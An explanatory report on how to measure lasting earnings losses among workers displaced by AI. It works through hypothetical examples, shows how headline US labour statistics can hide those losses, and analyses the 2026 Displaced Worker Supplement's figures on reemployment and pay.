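# Measuring AI job displacement: indicators that capture lasting earnings losses

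## What earnings scarring is and what an indicator must show

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished the position. Economists have followed displaced workers through tax and insurance records since the early 1990s. They find that, on average, these workers earn less than similar workers who kept their jobs, often long after finding new work. Economists call this lasting shortfall earnings scarring. *Do We Know Why Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?* (Carrington and Fallick, 2015), a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, reviews the research and puts the average shortfall at roughly 10 percent for more than 20 years.

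Employers announcing job cuts in 2026 have cited AI more often than any other reason, according to the Fortune article *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Governments would like to know whether the workers who lose those jobs face the same long decline in pay, and to know early enough to help them.

### Who counts as displaced

The official US definition of displaced workers, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job for one of the employer-side reasons above. It excludes people fired for misconduct and people who quit for a better offer. It also excludes graduates who can't find work, because they haven't lost a job, even if AI is the reason nobody is hiring them.

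The Bureau concentrates on long-tenured displaced workers, those who had held the lost job for at least three years. They made up 3.3 million of the 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025. This restriction is useful because a count of all layoffs would mix serious losses with many minor ones. American employers laid off about 7 percent of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, judged that many, perhaps most, job losses involve little financial hardship. The three-year cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, as Carrington and Fallick concede, and an indicator that covers only long-tenured workers leaves out some with shorter tenure whose losses are also large enough to matter.

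### One worker over ten years

Suppose an insurer pays a claims processor $60,000 a year. He is 40 and has worked there for eight years when the company eliminates his job. He is out of work for some months, then takes a similar job at a smaller firm for lower pay. If the insurer had kept him, his pay would have risen 1 percent a year after inflation.

The man is hypothetical, but his losses are based on Social Security earnings records. Davis and von Wachter studied men aged 50 or younger who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. For those who lost them during economic expansions, earnings losses equaled 23 percent of former pay in the first year and about 10 percent from the tenth year on. The table assumes the losses shrink steadily in between. All amounts are adjusted for inflation and rounded.

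| Year after job loss | What he earns | What he would have earned | Shortfall against his old $60,000 | Earnings loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $46,800 | $60,600 | $13,200 | $13,800 |
| 3 | $49,800 | $61,800 | $10,200 | $12,000 |
| 6 | $54,100 | $63,700 | $5,900 | $9,600 |
| 10 | $60,300 | $66,300 | none | $6,000 |

The third column shows the counterfactual, the earnings path he would have had without the job loss. Researchers can't observe this path, so they estimate it from a comparison group, usually workers of similar age, tenure and past pay who stayed with their employers. The size of the estimated loss depends on which workers they choose.

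By year ten, the claims processor earns slightly more than on the day he lost his job, but $6,000 a year less than if he had kept it, because he missed the raises that people who stayed received. An indicator of scarring has to capture that $6,000 gap. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot, because it would count him as recovered.

His path is also an average. Some displaced workers end up earning more than before, while others never get near their old pay.

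### Joblessness and lower pay

The claims processor's $13,800 loss in the first year has two parts. He earns nothing until he starts a new job, and the new job then pays less than the old one, possibly for the rest of his career.

Most earnings files cannot separate lost hours from lower hourly pay, because they record pay but not hours. Washington State is an exception, since employers there report both. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used the state's files to follow people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. In the first year, almost all of the earnings loss came from lost hours. By the fifth year, a large part came from lower hourly pay. The exact shares differ in the published version (Lachowska and colleagues, 2020), but hourly wages there also dropped at displacement and recovered slowly.

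The reemployment rate, the share of displaced workers who hold any job on the survey date, tracks the loss that ends when a worker finds a new job. The claims processor counts as a success by this measure within a year, even though most of his lifetime loss is still ahead of him. About two-thirds of long-tenured workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 had a job in January 2026, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of them face similar lasting losses.

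The two losses are related, though. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used wage records that began with workers in five US states. It found that people who went longer without work also had larger losses years later, so joblessness may lower pay even after it ends.

### Why pay stays lower

The oldest explanation for earnings scarring is that workers build up skills that are worth more in one firm, occupation or industry than elsewhere. Carrington and Fallick give the example of someone who can run a specialised lathe that only one machine shop uses. If the skill is instead specific to an occupation or industry, the worker can take it to a new employer as long as the occupation still has openings.

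Lost seniority works differently. Some employers pay people less than their work is worth in the early years and more later on, to encourage them to stay. A worker who loses such a job in mid-career has accepted the low early pay but misses the higher pay that was meant to follow. Other workers lose a good match, a job that suited them and took years of moving between jobs to find, and have to start the search again.

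The new employer may also pay less. Profitable or unionised firms often pay above the going rate, and a worker who loses a job at one may not get into another. Hiring managers may take a layoff as a sign of a weak worker. Displacement also harms health, particularly mental health, which can hold down earnings. The new job may not last either, and Fallick and colleagues note that part of the persistent loss they measured may come from later spells without work.

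Researchers disagree about how much each of these matters, especially the move to a worse-paying employer. In Washington State, Lachowska and colleagues found that lost employer premiums explained only 17 percent of the losses, while the loss of a good match explained more than half of the fall in wages. They also found that 70 percent of displaced workers moved to firms with the same or a higher premium and still took large wage cuts. For Ohio, *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* puts the employer's share at about a quarter overall and up to half for some manufacturing workers.

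Lost skills may not fully explain lasting earnings losses. Carrington and Fallick compare two workers who have each spent ten years at the same firm. One is laid off, quickly finds another job and stays there for ten years, yet on average still earns substantially less than the one who never left. If lost skills were the only cause, they would take more than a decade to rebuild, which Carrington and Fallick find hard to believe for most jobs. Such a long rebuilding time is more plausible for skills that apply across a whole occupation.

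If AI lowers demand for claims processing everywhere, moving to another insurer will not restore a claims processor's pay. Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (2026) that Goldman Sachs economists found a similar pattern with earlier technologies, which pushed displaced workers into less skilled occupations.

When a worker loses a wage premium, the employer or its customers may gain that money. Earnings losses measure the harm to workers, but they are a poor guide to the cost to the economy.

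### Three questions for an indicator

An indicator can be designed to show how many workers are displaced, how much they lose, or whether AI is the cause. Its designer has to decide which question it is for, because a good measure for one can be useless for the others.

A count of displaced workers can make the year with smaller total earnings losses look worse. In a hypothetical example, employers displace 100,000 workers in one year and 40,000 in another. Workers in the first group go on to lose an average of $2,000 a year, and those in the second lose an average of $10,000. The count is two and a half times as high in the first year, but yearly losses total $200 million for the first group and $400 million for the second.

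Measuring a worker's earnings loss requires estimating what he would have earned had he kept his job. Attributing that loss to AI also requires estimating whether he would have lost the job if AI had not existed. For example, an insurer may have abolished a claims processor's position because software now reads the claims, or because it hired too many people a few years earlier, and we can't tell which from the processor's later pay.

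### AI exposure

Most researchers lack direct evidence of the cause, so they start from the occupation. They use an AI exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is observed doing. In a simplified version, a researcher lists an occupation's tasks and has raters, either people or language models, judge which ones AI could perform. If the raters pick six of the ten tasks listed for claims processing, the score is 0.6. The researcher then checks whether jobs or pay have fallen further in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones.

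Scores of what AI could do can differ a good deal from scores of what people already use it for. Brookings points to several clerical and office occupations that rank high on potential and low on current use. Even scores meant to measure the same thing disagree, so indicators built on different scores can give different answers about the same labour market.

Workers exposed to AI will also not necessarily be displaced. A claims processor whose software drafts the letters may handle more claims and keep his job. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) describe exposure as potential changes to tasks, "not inevitable displacement". They also found that exposed workers differ greatly in how well they could adapt. About 6.1 million Americans, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are highly exposed and have little capacity to adapt.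 A high exposure score can identify an occupation to monitor, but it should never be used as a count of people harmed.

### Two kinds of evidence

The main American survey of job loss is a supplement to the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. It began in 1984 and takes place every second January. Interviewers ask whether anyone in the household lost a job in the past three calendar years, why, and what the person earns now. This gives researchers the reason for the loss and the worker's occupation, which they need to assign an exposure score. Results arrive fairly quickly. The Bureau published the January 2026 findings in August, for example. But the survey records each job loss only once, between a few weeks and three years afterwards. It has no comparison group, and people misremember their old pay. Davis and von Wachter note that, largely for these reasons, it tends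 to show smaller losses than official earnings records do.

Administrative records are data that governments collect to run taxes or social insurance, such as the quarterly wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. They show what each employer paid each worker, in some cases for decades, so researchers can compare displaced workers with similar people who stayed. They do not show why a job ended, so researchers usually use the mass-layoff rule, which counts a departure as displacement when the employer shrinks by about 30 percent or more. An insurer that closes its claims department while hiring elsewhere would not meet that threshold. Most US wage reports also omit occupation, which makes it hard to assign exposure scores to workers.

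Both sources miss people who anticipate layoffs and leave before they happen. These people tend to lose much less in earnings, so the workers who are counted may be those who lose the most.

### Speed against accuracy

If the claims processor loses his job in December 2026, his ten-year earnings loss can't be measured until after December 2036, once the records have been processed. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody displaced by the generation of AI that followed can have ten years of later earnings on record before late 2032. The technology will have changed by then, and Brookings warns that even robust findings about today's models could quickly become obsolete.

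Much faster measures exist. The US government publishes the number of new claims for unemployment benefits every week, and it typically starts to rise before a recession begins. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates its measures of employment in AI-exposed occupations monthly, hoping to spot changes before they appear in national totals. Neither series shows what people earn after losing their jobs.

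The practical compromise is to use an early signal, measurable within about a year of job loss, that predicts the later earnings loss. Time out of work is the obvious candidate. Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 have taken about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg. Treating that extra month as a sign of a decade of lower earnings assumes that AI displacement will follow the pattern of earlier job losses, because only earlier cohorts have been followed long enough to test the link. That assumption is weakest where AI cuts demand for a whole occupation at once, which is also where an early warning would be most useful.

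## How headline labour statistics hide the losses

None of the best-known labour figures follows a worker from the job he lost to the one he holds a year later. Statistical agencies publish most of them within a few weeks, which makes them attractive as early warnings of AI displacement. Statisticians designed them to describe the whole economy, and several do that well, but large losses for a small group may barely move any of them.

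### Fifty lost jobs in one town

A hypothetical town has 960 people in work and 40 unemployed. Fifty of those in work lose jobs that paid $1,200 a week. A year later, 40 of the fifty have new jobs at $800 a week, two are looking for work, and eight have left the labour force, meaning they neither have a job nor are looking for one. The other 910 workers, who averaged $1,000 a week before the job losses, have all had 3 percent raises. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone with a job works 40 hours a week for one employer, the 40 people unemployed at the start are still looking, and nobody moves in or out.

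| Measure | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Average weekly pay | $1,010 | $1,020 |
| Jobs on employers' payrolls | 960 | 950 |
| Share of the fifty with a job | 100% | 80% |
| Combined weekly earnings of the fifty | $60,000 | $32,000 |

The fifty displaced workers together earn 47 percent less than they did before. If they had kept their jobs and received the same 3 percent raise as everyone else, they would be earning an average of $61,800, so the loss against that counterfactual is 48 percent. An official who saw only the first four rows might conclude that the town had coped well, because unemployment is up only slightly, average pay has risen 1 percent, and four in five of the displaced workers have jobs again.

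Of the $28,000 a week that the fifty lost, $16,000 is from lower pay in their new jobs and $12,000 is from the ten people without work. The town's total pay has hardly changed, because the 910 got raises totalling $27,300 a week.

### The unemployment rate

Each month, US government interviewers ask about 60,000 households what their members did during one week. The technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) sets out the definitions. Anyone who did any paid work that week is employed. People are unemployed if they had no work, were available for it and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. People expecting to be recalled from a layoff don't need to have looked. Everyone else is outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the employed and unemployed combined.

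In the town, the 40 people who took a one-third pay cut still count as employed. The eight who stopped looking for work are left out of the unemployment rate, which would be 5.0 percent instead of 4.2 if they had kept searching.

In October 2026 the United States had 7.1 million unemployed people. Another 6.0 million outside the labour force wanted a job, and 4.8 million were working part time because they couldn't get full-time hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes broader rates that include some of these people, but none includes someone who has moved from one full-time job to another that pays less.

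The unemployment rate can be hard to interpret. In November 2026 it fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that most people who want work already have it, while another called it "shockingly weak". One month of data can't show who is right, since an employment change in the household survey has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. Over the year, though, the labour force shrank by 1 million, and the unemployment rate doesn't show how many of those people retired and how many lost a job and stopped looking.

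The unemployment rate has an advantage over benefit records because it doesn't depend on who qualifies for unemployment insurance. It includes jobless freelancers and people whose benefits have run out, as long as they are still looking for work.

### Flows in and out of unemployment

The unemployment rate depends on how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly unemployed people find them. Suppose a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one. If nobody leaves the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*), and the average spell without work lasts 1/*f* months. The table applies that formula to four hypothetical labour markets.

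| Labour market | Workers losing a job each month | Unemployed finding a job each month | Unemployment rate | Average time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0% | 25% | 3.8% | 4 months |
| More layoffs | 1.25% | 25% | 4.8% | 4 months |
| Less hiring | 1.0% | 20% | 4.8% | 5 months |
| Fewer layoffs and less hiring | 0.8% | 20% | 3.8% | 5 months |

Unemployment rises by the same amount whether employers lay off more people or hire fewer. When they do less of both, the rate doesn't move, even though anyone who loses a job now takes a month longer to find another. Longer spells without work are associated with larger earnings losses years later, so displaced workers can be much worse off even when the unemployment rate hasn't changed. The economist Heather Long described the American labour market as "low hire, low fire".

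AI may be affecting unemployment mainly through hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper by two Federal Reserve economists, matches people in the household survey to AI exposure scores for their occupations. It then tracks how often people in each exposure group lost and found jobs. The most exposed group works in occupations where AI could speed up at least three-quarters of the tasks, and includes software developers, bookkeepers and insurance claims clerks.

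Unemployment in that group rose 1.4 percentage points after large language models arrived at the end of 2022, compared with 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. Most of the difference came from a fall in job-finding. Job loss rose only slightly more than elsewhere.

If unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by 1.4 percentage points, the national rate would barely change. These workers make up about 4 percent of the labour force, so the rise would add less than 0.06 points to a figure that the Bureau publishes to one decimal place. Comparing unemployment levels between groups would not help either, because exposed workers normally have low unemployment. From 2012 to 2026, the rate averaged 3.7 percent in the most exposed group and 7.6 percent in the least exposed.

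Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that large language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the level that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, by about 0.2 points. Hiring of highly exposed workers showed signs of recovery in the first half of 2026, and the Budget Lab at Yale had earlier found no link between AI exposure and unemployment. In support of their estimate, the least exposed workers usually suffer most in a downturn, so an ordinary slowdown should have hurt them more than highly exposed workers, the opposite of the observed pattern.

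Their main analysis leaves out moves into and out of the labour force, because the survey often lacks an occupation for those people. It would therefore also miss the town's eight dropouts. If Ahn and Carollo are right about hiring, any indicator that counts only layoffs will show little sign of trouble while displaced workers have a harder time finding jobs.

### Average hourly earnings

The Bureau also surveys employers each month and calculates average hourly earnings by dividing the total gross pay of private-sector employees by the hours they were paid for. Calvillo and Downing (2016), in *One hundred years of Current Employment Statistics*, note that people often mistake this average for a wage rate. The average includes overtime premiums, leaves out benefits and irregular bonuses, and changes whenever the mix of high-paid and low-paid work changes.

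Average pay can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs, which economists call a composition effect. Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), in *The Illusion of Wage Growth*, explain it with a restaurant whose owner earns $75,000 and employs two servers at $27,000 each, for an average of $43,000. When the pandemic hits, she lays off both servers, and average pay rises to $75,000 though nobody has had a raise.

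Nationally, median weekly earnings of full-time workers were 10.4 percent higher in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. For people who had worked full time all year, earnings growth was almost 8 percentage points lower.

Average pay in the town rises 1 percent, but nobody there gets a 1 percent raise. The 910 workers who kept their jobs get 3 percent, and the 40 who found new jobs take a one-third pay cut. The average also looks better when displaced workers do worse. If none of the fifty had found work, it would have risen 1.9 percent, because there would have been no $800 jobs to pull it down. If the lost jobs had paid only $800 a week and nobody had been reemployed, average pay would have risen 4.1 percent, more than anyone's raise.

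The direction of the composition effect therefore depends on who loses work. In most recessions, low-paid workers lose their jobs first and the average wage rises. Workers in AI-exposed occupations tend to be better paid, so their displacement would more likely lower it. The investment firm PIMCO's *Counterintuitive Labor Market Shifts Constrain Measured US Wage Gains* (2026) reports such a downward effect this year, with higher-paid people leaving full-time work for part-time jobs, unemployment or retirement. PIMCO thinks early effects of AI are very likely part of the cause, along with an ageing workforce and immigration policy.

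But a drag on average pay doesn't necessarily mean harm. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2016) found such a drag during the mid-2010s recovery, when well-paid older workers were retiring and low-paid workers were moving into full-time jobs.

Statisticians can remove the composition effect. The Bureau's Employment Cost Index tracks pay for a fixed set of jobs, and Crust and colleagues used only people who stayed in full-time work. Both methods measure the raises that employers are paying more accurately. But the correction makes earnings scarring harder to detect, because it removes displaced workers from the sample. In the town, the corrected figure would show growth of 3 percent.

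### Net payroll employment

The monthly jobs figure in the news comes from the same survey of employers. Each employer reports how many people it paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the Bureau publishes the change in the total. A change of about 122,000 is statistically significant, while the household survey requires a much larger one. Once a year, the Bureau corrects the total against nearly complete tax records. The figure is probably the best monthly measure of overall demand for labour, but the first estimates can still be revised. When the Bureau reported the loss of 6,000 jobs in November, it also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

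The published jobs number is a net change, so new jobs offset lost ones. If a town loses fifty jobs and gains forty, the number shows a loss of ten. Nationally, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November while health care gained 17,000. The total would be the same whether or not former hospitality workers got the health care jobs, and whatever those jobs paid.

The survey also counts jobs instead of people and does not distinguish full-time from part-time work. Suppose ten of the town's forty reemployed workers had each combined two part-time jobs to reach $800 a week. The payroll count would then be 960, the same as before anyone lost a job.

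### Employer-reported layoffs

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) does record gross movements. Each month a sample of employers reports job openings, hires and separations, with layoffs listed separately from quits. In the town, JOLTS would count all fifty job losses in the month they happened. It would not show what the workers had earned, how long they had held their jobs or what happened to them afterwards.

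Total layoffs are so large that serious losses are easy to miss. Davis and von Wachter estimate that there were about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011. If employers displaced an extra 100,000 long-tenured workers in a quarter, that total would rise by about 1 percent, and the layoff rate would rise by 0.08 percentage points as a share of employment. By comparison, the quarterly layoff rate rose by 2.1 points during the recession that began in 2007.

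Broad counts of job loss can also understate a bad period. JOLTS didn't exist in the early 1980s, but Davis and von Wachter calculated job destruction, the jobs lost at shrinking and closing workplaces. At firms with 50 or more employees, it rose by a little over half, from 11.6 percent a year in 1979 to 18.3 percent in 1983. The share of long-tenured men at firms of that size who were displaced in mass layoffs more than doubled, from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983.

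Another limitation of JOLTS is that it covers only about 16,000 workplaces and has no information on occupation, as Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. Ahn and Carollo therefore had to use online job advertisements to divide its openings among occupations. Its figures on hires may be more useful than its figures on layoffs for measuring the effects of AI.

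### Advance layoff notices

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger American employers to give notice before a mass layoff or plant closure. These notices are the only common measure available before workers lose their jobs, and state and local governments use them to arrange help. If the town's fifty workers all had the same large employer, a notice could identify the whole group while they were still being paid.

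Workers laid off by a dozen small firms would not appear in any WARN notice. According to Beech, WARN data leave out smaller employers, independent contractors and remote workers. Leaving out remote workers matters particularly for AI, since Ahn and Carollo found that remote work is more common in AI-exposed occupations. An employer also doesn't have to file a notice when it shrinks a department by not replacing people who leave.

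States do not pass layoff notices on to the federal government, so there is no official national total. A change in the law could fix some of these gaps, but even a complete set would only count jobs about to disappear, without tracking workers' later pay.

### Unemployment insurance claims

The weekly total of new claims for unemployment benefits is a count of actual applications, so it has no sampling error.

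Many unemployed people don't apply for unemployment benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) reports that, in a 2022 survey, only 26 percent of unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months had applied for benefits since their last job. Among those who had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 37 percent had applied and 22 percent had received benefits. More than half of the non-applicants thought they weren't eligible, and 17 percent expected to start work soon.

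At those rates, fewer than 20 of the town's fifty would have filed a claim, and 11 would have received benefits. Both numbers could be higher for people with steady, well-paid jobs, since some non-applicants in the survey had worked too little to qualify.

The share of unemployed people who apply also varies by education. Among those aged 25 and over, 23 percent of people with a bachelor's degree had applied, compared with 36 percent of those with only a high school diploma. Workers in AI-exposed occupations are more educated than average, so claims may undercount them more than they undercount factory or construction workers. Beech adds that freelancers generally can't claim, that some employers discourage applications to keep their taxes down, and that natural disasters and seasonal swings also affect the totals. Sorting claims by the AI exposure of the lost job would help attribute job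 losses to AI, but would still miss people who never filed.

New unemployment claims give good early warning of a recession, and the Conference Board, a business research group, includes them in its index of leading economic indicators. Davis and von Wachter found that layoffs, job destruction and the flow of people into unemployment also rise early.

Unemployment claims also start to fall before the economy starts to recover. By then, people who lost jobs in the recession still have most of their low-paid years ahead of them. Davis and von Wachter found that their earnings losses are larger throughout those years than the losses of people displaced in good times.

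## Reading the survey of displaced workers

The Displaced Worker Supplement is a survey of job loss conducted every second January. Until 2013 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also counted mass layoffs from unemployment claims, but those counts did not show what happened to the workers afterward. The supplement does, so anyone building an indicator of AI displacement will probably start there. Its results need careful reading, though, because the best-known figure on pay leaves out about 60 percent of long-tenured displaced workers.

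### What interviewers ask

Census Bureau interviewers spend about two minutes per household on the supplement, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Displaced Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey*, which puts the cost of the 2026 round at about $1 million. One person usually answers for everyone in the household. The questions come in this order:

1. The interviewer asks whether each person aged 20 or over lost or left a job in the past three calendar years for one of the employer-side reasons that define displacement, or a similar one. In January 2026 the window ran from January 2023 to December 2025.
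2. If the answer is yes, the interviewer asks for the specific reason. The options are a closure or move, insufficient work, an abolished position or shift, the end of a seasonal job, the failure of the person's own business, and some other reason.
3. People who give a closure or move, insufficient work or an abolished position count as displaced. For everyone else the questions about the lost job stop here.
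4. The interviewer asks displaced workers what year the job ended, how long they had held it, what it paid, and its industry and occupation.
5. The remaining questions cover what happened around the job loss and since, including written notice, time without work, unemployment benefits, any move to another area and current earnings.

The Bureau leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance translator whose clients switch to software does not count as displaced. Farber (2015), in *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, also notes that some employers cut staff by holding down pay until people quit. The survey counts those people as having left by choice.

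The survey runs every two years but covers the previous three, so successive rounds overlap by a year. Someone who lost a job in 2023 could report it in both January 2024 and January 2026, so the totals from successive rounds can't be added together. The two-year cycle also delays the results. A job that ended in January 2026 fell just outside the latest window, so interviewers will first ask about it in January 2028. If the Bureau keeps to its 2026 timetable, it will publish those results that August, 31 months after the job loss.

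### What the January 2026 round found

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that employers displaced 7.4 million people from 2023 to 2025, about 1.2 million more than from 2021 to 2023. The number of long-tenured workers among them grew from 2.6 million to 3.3 million. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of these long-tenured workers had a job, 18.3 percent were looking for one and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. Their reemployment rate had barely changed from 65.7 percent two years earlier.

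Pay changed much more. About 49 percent of long-tenured workers who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024).

Abolished positions account for about two-thirds of the rise in long-tenured displacement. Workers displaced this way increased from 967,000 to 1,477,000, while those displaced by closures and insufficient work together increased by about 235,000. The abolished-position category includes jobs lost to software as well as to ordinary reorganisations, and interviewers don't ask which was the cause.

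Displaced office and administrative support workers, many of whom are highly exposed to AI, had an unemployment rate of 29.5 percent, the highest of any occupational group for which the Bureau published a figure. Their reemployment rate was 63.9 percent, only about two points below the average, because few of them had stopped looking for work. An indicator that used the reemployment rate alone would not have shown their high unemployment.

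About 45 percent of long-tenured displaced workers received written notice that their jobs would end, so any warning system that relies on written notices will miss more than half of them.

### Rebuilding the 49 percent

The 49 percent figure comes from a table that compares reemployed workers' current pay with their old pay. The table covers people who lost a full-time job as an employee, now have another one and reported their earnings. Of these 1,342,000 people, 656,000 (48.9 percent) earned at least as much as before.

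The next table puts those people back among all 3,324,000 long-tenured displaced workers.

| Situation in January 2026 | Thousands | Share of all long-tenured displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed or out of the labour force | 1,128 | 34% |
| Working, but had not lost a full-time job as an employee | 254 | 8% |
| Lost a full-time job, now part time | 197 | 6% |
| Lost a full-time job, now self-employed or in unpaid family work | 152 | 5% |
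| Full time again, pay comparison missing | 251 | 8% |
| Full time again, earning less than before | 686 | 21% |
| Full time again, earning as much or more | 656 | 20% |

Only about 20 percent of long-tenured displaced workers are known to have matched their old pay in a full-time job. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the others had full-time jobs but did not report their earnings, and some had lost part-time jobs, so the full-time comparison does not apply to them.

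The published tables allow a rough correction. If the 251,000 people with missing pay matched their old earnings as often as those with reported pay, they would add about 123,000 to the numerator. If everyone without work had lost a full-time job, only the 254,000 would drop out of the total. Under both assumptions, the share would be 779,000 out of 3,070,000, or 25 percent. With or without this correction, the share is far below 49 percent. A government that wants to know how displaced workers are doing should include all of them in the denominator.

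### Two industries

Leaving out people without jobs can also change which group seems to be doing better. The table compares long-tenured workers from professional and business services, which include law, consulting and computer services, with those from manufacturing.

| | Professional and business services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 524,000 | 642,000 |
| Unemployed in January 2026 | 27.1% | 13.5% |
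| Out of the labour force | 12.6% | 17.9% |
| Full time again, with pay reported | 178,000 | 357,000 |
| Of those, earning as much as before or more | 102,000 (57%) | 156,000 (44%) |
| The same people as a share of all displaced | 19% | 24% |

By the usual measure, the share of displaced workers matching their old pay was 57 percent in professional and business services and 44 percent in manufacturing. But the professional and business services workers were twice as likely to be unemployed, and a smaller share of everyone displaced from that sector had matched their old pay in a full-time job.

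Missing answers explain part of this reversal. About 22 percent of the professional and business services workers with new full-time jobs had no pay comparison, against 6 percent in manufacturing. If these workers did as well as the others in their industry, the shares of all displaced workers become 25 percent in professional and business services and 26 percent in manufacturing. Professional and business services loses its lead in both calculations, but whether manufacturing workers did better on pay depends on how the workers with missing answers fared.

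An indicator that covers only people with jobs can improve when workers lose their jobs. Among 357,000 displaced manufacturing workers who had found new jobs, 117,000 earned at least 20 percent less than before. If all 117,000 lost their new jobs, the share of employed workers earning at least their old pay would rise from 44 to 65 percent.

### How many people stand behind a figure

The statistical part of the *Supporting Statement* reports that interviewers reach about 40,000 of the country's 132 million households, so each one represents about 3,300. Dividing a published count by 3,300 gives a rough idea of how many respondents it is based on.

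The 49 percent figure comes from about 400 respondents. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way at the 90 percent confidence level the Bureau uses. The fall from 62 percent is statistically significant at that level, since a gap of about 6 points would have been enough.

The industry comparison is less reliable. The pay figures come from about 54 people in professional and business services and 108 in manufacturing, and the 14-point gap between them is barely outside the margin of error. The unemployment gap is also 14 points, but it comes from about 350 people and is much more reliable.

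The Bureau doesn't publish percentages for groups of fewer than 75,000 workers, which is about 23 respondents. Insurance, where the claims processor worked, is just above that cutoff with 78,000. Its reemployment rate of 55.3 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 40 or 70 percent.

The small number of respondents is a serious problem for measuring AI displacement. The most exposed group in Ahn and Carollo's study makes up about 4 percent of the labour force. If employers displaced those workers in proportion to their numbers, the total of long-tenured displaced workers would include about 130,000 of them, an estimate based on some 40 respondents. Their reemployment rate would have to change by about 17 percentage points between survey rounds to be distinguishable from chance.

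Nonresponse adds error that a larger sample would not fix. In January 2024, about 31 percent of eligible households gave no interview, and 8 percent of people in the households that took part had no answers to the supplement.

### Old dollars and new dollars

The Bureau appears to compare old and new pay without adjusting for inflation. Neither its release nor the technical note mentions an adjustment, and Farber had to convert the survey's earnings to constant prices himself.

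Someone who lost a $1,000-a-week job in January 2023 and earned $1,000 a week in January 2026 counts as earning as much as before. If prices rose 3 percent a year in between, that pay buys about 8.5 percent less.

Adjusting for inflation would therefore lower the 49 percent, but the table on pay shows that the adjusted share would still be at least 23 percent. Of the 656,000 workers who earned at least as much as before, 302,000 earned at least 20 percent more. Prices rose by less than that over the three years, so those workers' pay rose in real terms. The other 354,000 earned between zero and 20 percent more, and some of them had fallen behind inflation.

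Inflation also complicates the comparison with 2024. Prices and wages rose faster from 2021 to 2023, which made it easier to match an old salary in dollars without matching its purchasing power. Slower inflation may explain part of the fall from 62 to 49 percent. Researchers could check by adjusting each worker's answers in both rounds for inflation, since interviewers ask what year the worker lost the job.

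### Adding a comparison group

The survey has no comparison group of its own. Farber, who analysed every round from 1984 to 2014, therefore used other people in the same monthly household survey to estimate what would have happened to displaced workers if they had not lost their jobs.

His method compares displaced full-time workers who found new full-time jobs with full-time workers in general. He measured how much the displaced workers' pay had changed. He then took samples of other workers from the three years before each supplement and from the month of the supplement, and measured how much average pay had risen after allowing for age, sex, race and education.

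The earlier samples include some people who went on to lose their jobs, which makes the comparison group look worse than it should. Farber corrects for this with the formula

loss = (*d* − *g*) / (1 − *θ*)

where *d* is the change in displaced workers' pay, *g* is the change in the comparison samples and *θ* is the share of workers who lost a job. If displaced workers' pay fell 7 percent, pay in the comparison samples rose 3 percent and 10 percent of workers lost a job, the estimated loss is 10 / 0.9, or about 11 percent. (Farber works in logarithms, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.)

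These are some of his results, after inflation.

| Years of job loss | Fall in displaced workers' pay | Raise they missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–91 | 11.3% | 1.8% | 13.1% |
| 1997–99 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 2005–07 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| 2007–09 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| 2011–13 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, workers displaced in 1997–99 appear to have lost almost nothing, and those displaced in 2005–07 appear to have done much worse. Relative to the comparison group, however, the workers displaced in 1997–99 lost more. Wages were growing quickly in the late 1990s, so displaced workers missed large raises, whereas there were no raises to miss in 2005–07.

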